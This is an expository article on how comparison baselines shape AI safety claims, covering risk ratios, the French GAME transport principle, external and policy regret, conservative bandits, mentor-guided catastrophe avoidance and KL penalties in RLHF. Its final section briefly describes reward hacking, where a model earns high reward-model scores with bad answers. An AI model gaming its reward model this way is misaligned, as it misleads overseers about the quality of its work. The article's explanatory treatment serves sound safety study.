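# How the choice of comparison baseline shapes claims that an AI system is safe

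## What a comparison baseline is and how it can reverse a safety claim

A comparison baseline is the alternative against which an assessor judges the safety of a system. It may be an average human driver for a driverless car, an internet search for a chatbot that answers questions about viruses, or the existing lines for a new metro line. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how algorithms improve with experience, calls this a "comparator". Most technical claims of safety rely on a baseline, though quite often nobody has said what it is. An engineer who calls a machine safe usually means that it is no worse than some alternative, not that it cannot hurt anyone.

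Official definitions of safety tend to leave the comparison to the rules for deciding which risks are acceptable, where it is easy to miss. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which covers risk assessment on the railways, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". A railway company may show that a risk is acceptable by comparing the new equipment with a "reference system", one that has proved acceptably safe in use. It may also follow a recognised code of practice or estimate the risk explicitly. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), two rules for automated vehicles, UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, similarly treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving performance as the baseline for deciding which risks are acceptable.

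A document can also use the two ideas without explaining how they relate. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes a white paper on automated driving for this. The white paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but its objective seems to be a "positive risk balance", which includes having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. A car could meet either standard without meeting the other.

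The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to publish summaries of their safety documents where publication would reduce risks. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes an exemption for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", a phrase that has no definite meaning until the comparison model is named.

### Absolute and marginal risk

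Absolute risk is the total probability of harm, or the expected amount of it, without comparison to a baseline. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a limit on absolute risk that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite as a model in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a system and the risk under a stated baseline. That baseline is often a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the system or its action had been different or absent. Researchers can't observe a counterfactual directly, so they have to reconstruct it from a control group, a historical record or a model.

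Write R₁ for the risk with the system and R₀ for the risk under the baseline. Two formulas then express the comparison:

risk difference = R₁ − R₀

risk ratio = R₁ / R₀

A risk ratio of 1.05 means 5% more risk than the baseline, and a ratio of 0.75 means 25% less. A little algebra connects the two:

risk difference = R₀ × (risk ratio − 1)

The same risk ratio means a large harm when the baseline risk is large and a tiny one when it is small. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. With invented round numbers, if heart attacks kill a million people a year and sharks kill ten, the first rise means 50,000 more deaths and the second means 0.5 more. Koessler and colleagues therefore want marginal risk expressed "in absolute, not relative, terms". "Absolute" here refers to the risk difference, which is still a marginal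 risk and still needs a baseline.

An AI system may worsen an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, or create a new one, such as the system escaping human control. For a new danger, R₀ is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk and the ratio is undefined.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the practical reason for comparing risks instead of measuring the total. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so the absolute risk of an AI model is very hard to quantify, but a comparison can be meaningful even if the underlying probabilities are uncertain. This is right, but by the algebra above, a relative increase in risk can't be converted into added harm without an estimate of R₀. For example, a trial might show that a model doubles the chance that a novice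 completes some dangerous task, without showing how much harm the model adds.

### Four kinds of baseline

In practice, people use four kinds of baseline: what happens without the system, what was achieved in the past, the best that could be achieved, and what law or ethics requires.

To judge whether a system caused a harm, it is natural to compare what happened with what would have happened *without the system*. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test: would the harm have occurred but for the model? Williams and colleagues illustrate a well-known weakness of the test with an asbestos example. A worker has spent time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so by the but-for test no owner did any harm. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every owner liable.

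*Past achievement* is easier to use as a baseline because records of it exist. A developer can compare a new model with its own previous model or with the models available in 2023. But past performance may have been poor, so a system can improve on it and still be dangerous.

The *best that could be achieved* is a more demanding baseline. Mathematicians use it when they score a learning algorithm against the best choice in hindsight. Safety engineers use a milder version called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator cannot defend a system by showing that the previous one was worse, because the comparison is with an improved version of the current system. The drawback is that someone has to know, or guess, what the improved version would have achieved.

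*Law or ethics* can supply a fixed standard that does not depend on how anything else performs. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Many such limits were originally derived from a baseline. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk acceptance criteria*, give an example from German transport engineering. The engineers started with children from 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die from technological causes (work, machines, transport, sport and the like), and put their risk at 2 in 10,000 per person per year. A new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000, which is 5% of that baseline. Fixed standards also vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies from one in a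 million per year down to one in a hundred billion.

Some alternatives belong to more than one of these kinds. A rival company's model is part of the world without one's own system, since people might use it instead. It can also become a standard of conduct, which is how the disputes over marginal risk in company policies begin.

### An invented example

Suppose an old system fails 4 times per 1,000 uses, a new one fails 3 times, and the best system anyone could build would fail once. People like the new system, so they go from 1,000 uses a year to 3,000.

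| Baseline | New system | Baseline figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, failures per 1,000 uses | 3 | 4 | 25% safer |
| Best attainable, failures per 1,000 uses | 3 | 1 | three times the risk |
| Old system, total failures per year | 9 | 4 | 5 more failures |

The same data support different claims. The manufacturer can advertise a 25% improvement, a critic can point out that two of every three failures were avoidable, and a hospital that treats the injured will see its caseload more than double. Both systems would pass a legal limit of 5 failures per 1,000 uses and fail a limit of 2, regardless of which is better.

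The last line of the table also assumes that people would otherwise have done nothing in place of the 2,000 extra uses. If they would have done the same job by hand, with 10 failures per 1,000 attempts, there would have been 4 + 20 = 24 failures without the new system, so the new system prevents 15. The new system reduces total harm if the activity that the extra uses replaced had more than 2.5 failures per 1,000 attempts, and adds to it below that rate. Testing the new system can't show which is the case, because that depends on what its users would have done otherwise.

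The growth in use is realistic for AI. Williams and colleagues expect accidental harms, such as bad health advice from a chatbot, to rise with the number of users.

### GAMAB, a baseline written into law

European transport engineers have used an explicit baseline for much longer than AI developers have. The French principle GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* or "globally at least as good", requires a new rail, metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system. French law now words it as "at least equivalent" and calls it GAME. STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, published its first guide to the principle in 2006.

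Readers of the principle disagree about what "at least" requires. Haugen and Rausand take it to require continuous improvement from one system to the next, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) similarly requires the new system to be safer than the old one. The current guide, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), requires only that safety not get worse. The two readings differ less in practice, because a 2017 decree requires builders to take account of progress in technical standards. A builder who copies a twenty-year-old tram must list every point on which standards have since changed, and either close or justify each gap.

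"Globally" means that a weakness in one part of the system is tolerable if another part makes up for it. But STRMTG rules out two such trade-offs. Builders may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. They also may not count the benefit of travellers switching from the road to the new line. A tram that draws people out of their cars could well save lives even if it were more dangerous than other trams, just as the new system in the example could prevent failures overall. STRMTG recognises this but prefers a past-performance baseline to a counterfactual one, because counting that benefit would inevitably make future systems less safe.

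The reference system must also be of the same type as the new one, such as a metro for a metro, and have operated for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. A new system cannot enter service on the grounds that it is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one. Two years without such an event is weak evidence about rare disasters, though. A line that derails once in fifty years on average has about a 96% chance of going two years without a derailment. This may be one reason why STRMTG puts compliance with current standards ahead of comparison, and why it does not accept a purely numerical case for the safety of a whole system.

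The French transport code now applies the same principle to driverless road transport. Under STRMTG's guide for that sector, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), a driverless system should be compared with another driverless system, except for components it shares with other kinds of transport. If no comparable system exists, the developer can carry out a specific safety study instead. The UN and EU vehicle rules use a human driver as the baseline. A driverless shuttle could be safer than human drivers but less safe than an older driverless shuttle.

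### The choices that fix a baseline

Evidence can settle whether a system is "safer than before" only once someone has specified the alternative, the population, the period, the outcomes and the unit of exposure.

The *alternative* needs to be described in detail, because a name like "human drivers" could mean the national average, drivers on the same kind of road in the same conditions, or only drivers who are sober and alert. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against simply using a national fatality rate as the baseline.

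The *population* is the group of people whose harm is counted. French law names passengers, operating staff and third parties. US nuclear regulators look at individuals within 1 mile of a plant for one limit and at everyone within 50 miles for another. An average over a wide population can hide a transfer of risk, for instance from people inside cars to pedestrians.

Koessler and colleagues observe that a 12-month *period* would suit the business year but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The date of the baseline also matters. If a company compares each version of a product only with the one before, and accepts 3% more risk each time, ten versions raise the risk by 34%, though no single increase looks serious. To prevent this on the railways, the European Commission requires a company judging whether a change is significant to count all the recent changes it had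 judged too small to matter.

The *outcomes* might be deaths only, or injuries and property damage too. How finely an assessor divides them affects how strict a limit is. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. If they had applied the limit of 100 to each hazard separately, they would have allowed roughly three times as much risk.

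The *unit of exposure* is what the assessor divides by, such as flight-hours in aviation, reactor-years in nuclear power, or uses in the invented example. A person deciding whether to use the system once needs the rate per use, while a public authority accountable for everyone harmed will want the total harm.

The party making a safety claim often chooses the comparison baseline too. The European railway regulation lets the company proposing a change decide whether to argue from a code of practice, a reference system or an explicit estimate. For driverless transport in France, the developer may propose the reference system, but an approved outside body must assess the choice because, according to STRMTG, the reference sets the level of safety the system must reach.

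## Regret: judging a learner against the best alternative in hindsight

Online learning is the part of learning theory that deals with repeated choices. In each round, an algorithm called the learner picks an action, suffers a loss that measures how badly the action turned out, and adjusts before picking again. Theorists judge the learner by its regret, which is how much more loss it suffered than some alternative would have over the same rounds. They don't demand the smallest possible loss, because achieving it would take knowledge of the future.

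Researchers who study regret also tend to assume very little about where the losses come from. They imagine an "adversary" that sets the losses, so that a guarantee holds even in the worst case. An *oblivious* adversary ignores what the learner did in earlier rounds. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives an example of one: the stock market as it appears to an investor too small to move prices. An *adaptive* adversary sets losses in response to the learner's past actions, as a rival trader might.

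Let xₜ be the learner's action in round t, T the number of rounds, and ℓₜ the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. The most common measure is external regret:

external regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

The first sum is what the learner actually lost. The second is what it would have lost by playing the best single action y in every round, with the history before each round kept as it actually was. If the learner chooses at random, theorists use expected losses.

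A learner is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Against an oblivious adversary, standard algorithms keep external regret to about √T. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

### The comparator class

The comparator class is the set of alternatives that the learner has to match. In the formula above, it contains every strategy that repeats a single action. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) calls such a set a "baseline policy class". Enlarging the class can never lower the regret, because the best member of the enlarged class is at least as good as the best member of the original.

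A hypothetical company runs one of two spam filters each day for 100 days. Filter A would fail on each of the last 40 days, and filter B would fail on each of the first 60. The company's learning algorithm switches between them and fails on 45 days.

| Comparator class | Failures of its best member | Regret of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Filter B every day | 60 | −15 |
| Filter A every day, or filter B every day | 40 | 5 |
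| Any schedule with at most one change of filter | 0 | 45 |

The learner beat filter B, nearly matched the better of the two filters, and did badly compared with a schedule that changed filters on day 61. The last comparison is an example of dynamic regret, in which the comparator may change over time. Dynamic regret suits changing environments where no single action stays good for long.

But a comparator that can change without limit is too strong to be useful. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show this with a coin-guessing game. In each round the opponent lays the coin on whichever side the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average. A comparator that can change every round is always right. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T rounds, so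 regret does not distinguish good learners from bad ones. Theorists who study dynamic regret therefore usually limit how much the comparator can change.

### Policy regret and the tit-for-tat example

Against an oblivious adversary, external regret is the loss that the learner would have avoided by repeating the best action. Against an adaptive adversary this reading fails, because a different action would have led to different losses later on. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the second sum in the formula then describes an impossible situation: the adversary reacts to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly takes others. They propose policy regret instead:

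policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ ℓₜ(y, …, y)

Now the comparator plays y in every round and incurs the losses that would have followed. If the adversary is oblivious, the two formulas give the same number.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much they can differ otherwise. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Because points are gains rather than losses, regret is the comparator's score minus the learner's.

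A learner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against that fixed sequence, always cooperating would earn only 3 points, so always defecting is the best single action and the external regret is 0. But if the learner had cooperated in every round, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned 300 points, so the policy regret is 196.

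A learner that always cooperates does earn 300. The opponent's record is now 100 cooperations, against which constant defection would have earned 500.

| Learner's action in every round | Points | Best score with the opponent's moves held fixed | External regret | Best score with the opponent reacting | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

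Measured by external regret, the defector played perfectly and the cooperator played badly, even though the cooperator earned almost three times as much. The mistake is to compare the cooperator's score with 500, which no strategy could have reached against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat responds to its opponent's moves. An engineer who tests a new driving policy by replaying recorded traffic makes the same mistake by assuming that the other drivers would have done the same things however the car behaved.

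Policy regret also depends on the comparator class. Liu and colleagues let the comparator change its action over time while the opponent still reacts. They find that it can improve on constant cooperation only by defecting in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. With the payoffs used here, that defection gains 2 points, so the cooperator's policy regret is 2 instead of 0, however long the game lasts.

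A learner can have low external regret because it behaves badly. Arora and colleagues describe such a learner as "learning how to make its competitors look bad". In their example, the adversary always responds to one particular action by imposing the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the learner does then. A learner that keeps taking this action suffers the maximum loss in almost every round. External regret is calculated with the learner's past actions unchanged, so every comparator suffers the same losses and the learner's regret stays close to zero.

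### What a learner can guarantee

Policy regret is the more meaningful measure, but a learner cannot always keep it low. The 2012 paper proves that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to T. The adversary picks an action that the learner takes in the first round with some probability p above zero. If the learner takes that action first, the loss in every later round is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The learner's expected loss is therefore p(T − 1), while a comparator that repeats any other action loses nothing. With two actions, the learner takes one of them first with probability at least one half, so the adversary can make its expected loss at least 49.5 over 100 rounds. The learner's external regret is still zero, because after the first round all actions have the same loss.

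The first choice in this example is an irreversible mistake that a learner can reliably avoid only with outside help, such as advice from a mentor. The usual way to rule out such cases is to assume that the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. No action can then affect the loss more than m rounds later.

Under that assumption Arora and colleagues can convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret. They divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds each. The algorithm picks one action per batch, repeats it for the whole batch, and learns only from the average loss. The first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier choices, but the rest show what the action leads to when the learner sticks with it. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret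 of the converted one is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term, which comes from learning only once per batch, grows with batch length. The second, which counts the contaminated rounds, shrinks as batches get longer. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end. For an algorithm whose external regret grows as √J, a batch length of around T^(1/3) best balances the first two terms and gives a policy regret of around T^(2/3). With a million rounds, that means 10,000 batches of 100 rounds. A similar bound holds against comparators that may switch actions a fixed number of times. It grows with the cube root of that number, so allowing eight times as many switches roughly doubles it.

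Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues then showed that T^(2/3) is close to the best possible, at least if the range of the losses can drift slowly from round to round. The table gives the rates, without constants and logarithmic factors, for a learner that sees after each round the loss each action would have incurred.

| What the loss depends on | Attainable policy regret | Average per round over a million rounds |
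|---|---|---|
| The current action | √T | 0.001 |
| The current action and a fixed number of recent ones | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| The whole history | T | does not shrink |

The 2012 paper also warns that readers are likely to misread a published guarantee for Exp3, a widely used algorithm that picks actions at random and favours those that have done well. The guarantee is regret of about √T against "adaptive" adversaries, but it is for external regret, so it doesn't contradict the last line of the table. The paper describes an adversary that defeats Exp3 by copying its calculations and setting the loss of each action equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. Exp3 ends up choosing evenly among all the actions and losing a steady amount per round, while a learner that repeated any one action would lose very little on average. A buyer who read only "low regret against adaptive adversaries"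 could not tell which kind of regret the seller meant.

### When low external regret rules out low policy regret

A learner with low policy regret can still have high external regret, so policy regret is not simply the stricter test. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an environment with bounded memory in which every sequence of actions with low regret of either kind has high regret of the other kind, meaning regret that grows in proportion to T.

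The simplest version has two actions, 0 and 1, and rewards that depend on the current action and the previous two. If the learner played 1 in the last two rounds, playing 1 again earns half a point and playing 0 earns a full point. In all other cases, the learner earns nothing.

The best long-run plan is to play 1 forever, which earns about 50 points per 100 rounds. But in nearly every round, with the history held fixed, a 0 would have earned a full point. External regret counts all of those points toward the comparator's score, about 100 in total, so a learner who follows the best plan still has an external regret of about 50. No player could achieve the comparator's score, because a single 0 spoils the next two rounds.

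To keep external regret low, the learner must almost always play 0 when a 0 would earn the full point. It then has to play 1 twice before it can earn anything again, so it gets at most one point every three rounds. The cycle 1, 1, 0 achieves this rate with zero external regret. It earns about 33 points per 100 rounds, which leaves a policy regret of about 17. The published proof includes the stronger claim that low external regret forces the average reward down to zero. The cycle is a counterexample to that claim, but the theorem still holds because 33 is well short of 50.

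Such an environment is artificial, and the same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players in a repeated game use *stable* no-external-regret algorithms, because both then have low policy regret as well. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves would change its own behaviour only slightly. Exp3 is stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because one defection flips its next move, so the theorem does not apply to the 100-round example. A safety claim that rests on external regret therefore needs some evidence about how sharply the people or systems interacting with the learner react to its actions.

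### Recent guarantees for policy regret

Since 2024, theorists have extended policy regret to settings closer to those in which AI systems operate. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games in which each action also changes the situation the players face next. In one example, a government learns to set taxes while its citizens respond by moving to places with lower rates. The comparator in these games is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

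They find that bounded memory is no longer enough. Even if the opponent follows a fixed rule and looks only at the learner's current policy, the learner may have to try every policy to find a good one. With 10 situations, 5 steps and 2 actions, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, about a quadrillion. They therefore assume the opponent is *consistent*, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree on what to do in some situation, the opponent responds to both the same way there. Policy regret then grows only as √T.

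Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the √T rate even when the learner can't see the full situation. One motivating case is a self-driving car among human drivers who adapt to it. The algorithm picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable model of the world that still fits the data. It runs that policy for a few episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent's response can settle, and then collects data. It collects for up to 2 episodes with the first policy, 4 with the next, then 8 and so on, but stops early if the new data contradict the model. Without this check, it could stay with a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of all the episodes. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general.

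This is better than the T^(2/3) that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed to be unavoidable, but the results are consistent because their adversary can change the losses from round to round, whereas Arora's opponent follows one fixed response rule. That rule must also vary smoothly with the learner's policy and depend only on recent policies, or give older ones rapidly fading weight. The learner's observations must reveal enough about the hidden situation. The theorem does not cover an attacker who behaves predictably for a year and then changes tactics, and Arora lists opponents that change over time as an open problem. The planning step is also too hard to compute in general, so the result establishes how much data a learner needs but not that anyone can run the algorithm on a car.

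Other papers from 2026 relax different assumptions. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the adversary unlimited memory but caps the total strength of its reactions at an amount that grows as √T. Liu and colleagues allow the comparator to change slowly and to react to the opponent. They prove that regret can grow in proportion to T if the comparator changes too fast, or if either the comparator or the opponent has perfect memory.

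### What "no-regret" says about harm

Regret measures a difference, so a no-regret guarantee concerns marginal risk. Suppose that the loss is 1 in each round where a system injures someone and 0 otherwise, and that the learner's policy regret over a million rounds is 1,000. If the best policy in the comparator class injures someone once in every thousand rounds, the learner causes about 2,000 injuries where that policy would have caused 1,000. If every policy in the class injures someone in half of all rounds, the learner causes about 501,000 injuries and has the same regret. The guarantee doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past in other respects, but to turn it into a limit on absolute risk, someone has to show that the class contains a safe policy.

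The guarantee also covers only what the loss function measures. When two learners that minimise external regret play the prisoner's dilemma, both end up defecting and each earns 1 point per round, instead of the 3 each would earn if both cooperated. Their policy regret is also low, because neither could have done better by cooperating alone. A regulator responsible for both players would compare their joint 2 points per round with the 6 available, but neither player's regret includes that shortfall.

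The standard theorems on regret require losses to lie within a fixed range, typically from 0 to 1. To fit minor injuries and disasters on this scale, a designer might assign a loss of 1 to a disaster that kills a thousand people and a tiny loss to a bruise. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds averages only 0.001 per round, but it could mean a thousand more disasters than the best policy would have caused.

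## Guarantees measured against a trusted policy or a mentor

A learner with low regret over a million rounds can still do serious damage early on, while it tries out bad actions. One remedy is to add a second comparator, a known baseline policy such as the one already in use, and require the learner never to fall far behind it while still keeping its regret low.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study the simplest version. Their example is a fictional company that wants an algorithm to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. This is a "bandit" problem, which means that the learner sees only the reward of the action it picked. At every time t, the learner must satisfy

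total reward up to t ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline policy would have earned up to t

For the company, α is 0.1.

### Saving a budget before exploring

The learner's budget is its total reward so far minus the required minimum. If the baseline earns an average of μ₀ per round, each round of following it adds αμ₀ to the budget, because the required minimum rises by only (1 − α)μ₀. A round spent on an untested action may earn nothing, which reduces the budget by (1 − α)μ₀.

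If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. Each baseline round earns 0.05 more than that, so 100 of them build a surplus of 5. A trial that earns nothing reduces the surplus by 0.45, so the learner can safely run 11 trials. Even if all 11 earn nothing, it will have earned 50 over 111 rounds, just above the required 49.95. A twelfth failure would leave it with 50 when it needs 50.4.

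A simple approach is to follow the baseline until the budget covers the worst that an ordinary learning algorithm could do, then switch to that algorithm. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here. Their own algorithm explores while it builds up the budget. In each round it selects the most promising action, makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after taking it, and follows the baseline instead if that estimate is negative. This adds a term to the regret rather than multiplying it. With four untested actions and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary regret of 2,000 becomes 40,000 under the first approach and 2,080 under the second. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

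The constraint suits revenue better than injuries, because it lets earlier rewards offset later losses. After a million baseline rounds, the learner in the example has a budget of 50,000, enough for more than 111,000 consecutive rounds with no reward. Few hospitals would accept such a run if the reward counted patients treated without injury.

### When an action changes what comes later

Going back to the baseline always rebuilds the budget in a bandit problem, but it may not in reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. If a warehouse robot tries a new route and knocks over a shelf, it will earn less reward on its old route too. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can look safe for a single step but lead to a state from which the learner cannot meet the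 constraint.

It is also less clear what the learner should compare. Garcelon and colleagues consider four possibilities:

- *Long-run averages* of the policies are easy to define, but a policy with a good average may earn very little in the period that matters.
- *Rewards actually received* are too strict, since even the best policy would sometimes break the constraint through bad luck.
- *Expected reward over all possible runs* of the algorithm would be fair, but the learner sees only one run and can't estimate it well.
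- *Expected reward of the policies the algorithm actually chose* removes most of the luck, and the learner can estimate it from its own data.

They adopt the last and compare it with what the baseline would be expected to earn from the start. Their algorithm satisfies the constraint with high probability while still learning to perform well. But they assume that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. Under this assumption, the robot will always get back to a warehouse with its shelves upright, so no mistake is permanent.

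### Asking a mentor about irreversible mistakes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow permanent mistakes. In each round their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

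chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. An ordinary no-regret guarantee would be too weak, because a small average regret per round can still add up to near-certain catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

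The agent never observes the payoffs, since people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying the mentor's action from one input to another at distance d adds at most L × d to the risk, for some constant L.

Even with this assumption, any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section doesn't help in another. They use more sections than the agent has queries, but fewer than there are rounds. For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L =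 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

This proof needs mentors whose policies can be arbitrarily complicated. Regret and the query rate both approach zero if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by standard methods when nothing catastrophic can happen. (Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are spread out enough. Both dimensions measure how complicated a pattern of actions the class can fit.)

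The algorithm that achieves this has two parts. A standard learning method makes mistakes rare by consulting the mentor at random times and giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. The agent also keeps the risk from each mistake small by asking for help whenever its input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a reward and whose actions change what they face next. In one example, an agent chooses between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. Some earlier research compared an agent with the best it could do from wherever it had ended up. An agent in Hell would then score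 perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent in the same place and has each face the consequences of its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven, the agent in Hell has a regret of T − 1, almost the maximum. As with policy regret, the comparator gets credit for the better situations its actions would have led to.

How fast the agent improves depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe its situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on its catastrophe regret, query rate and average shortfall in reward all shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. With one dimension and a million rounds, this is about 0.03. With ten dimensions it is about 0.53, and reaching 0.1 would take 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with existing data could improve this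 considerably. Their algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has for real systems.

### How safe the mentor has to be

Neither paper assumes that the mentor is optimal, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each round gets through 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent with zero regret has the same chance, so it will probably cause a catastrophe within those 1,000 rounds.

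| Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round | In 1,000 rounds | In 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

A comparison with a bad enough mentor can become meaningless. In the top right cell of the table, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.000045. The 2024 paper defines regret as the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's, so an agent certain to cause a catastrophe in the first round has a regret of only 0.000045. The 2025 paper subtracts the logarithms of the two chances, which amounts to using a ratio, so the same agent has infinite regret. But an agent that exactly matched this mentor would have zero regret by either measure and still be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

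Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest that it may be better not to build the application, in which case the baseline is having no system at all. The number of rounds matters as much as the mentor's skill, so a surgeon whose risk is acceptable over a career might be a poor mentor for software that handles as many cases in a week.

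### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers of language models have used a looser form of the same idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The model may learn to get high scores with bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

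objective = expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the trained model's outputs, where p is the probability of an output under the trained model and q is its probability under the reference. If the trained model always does something that the reference does once in 22,000 times, the divergence is about 10. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for keeping the divergence small: the reward model learned from the initial model's answers, so it should stay accurate as long as the trained model gives similar ones.

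The penalty rules out anything the reference would never do, because the reference gives it zero probability, which would make the divergence infinite. But if the reference sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes.

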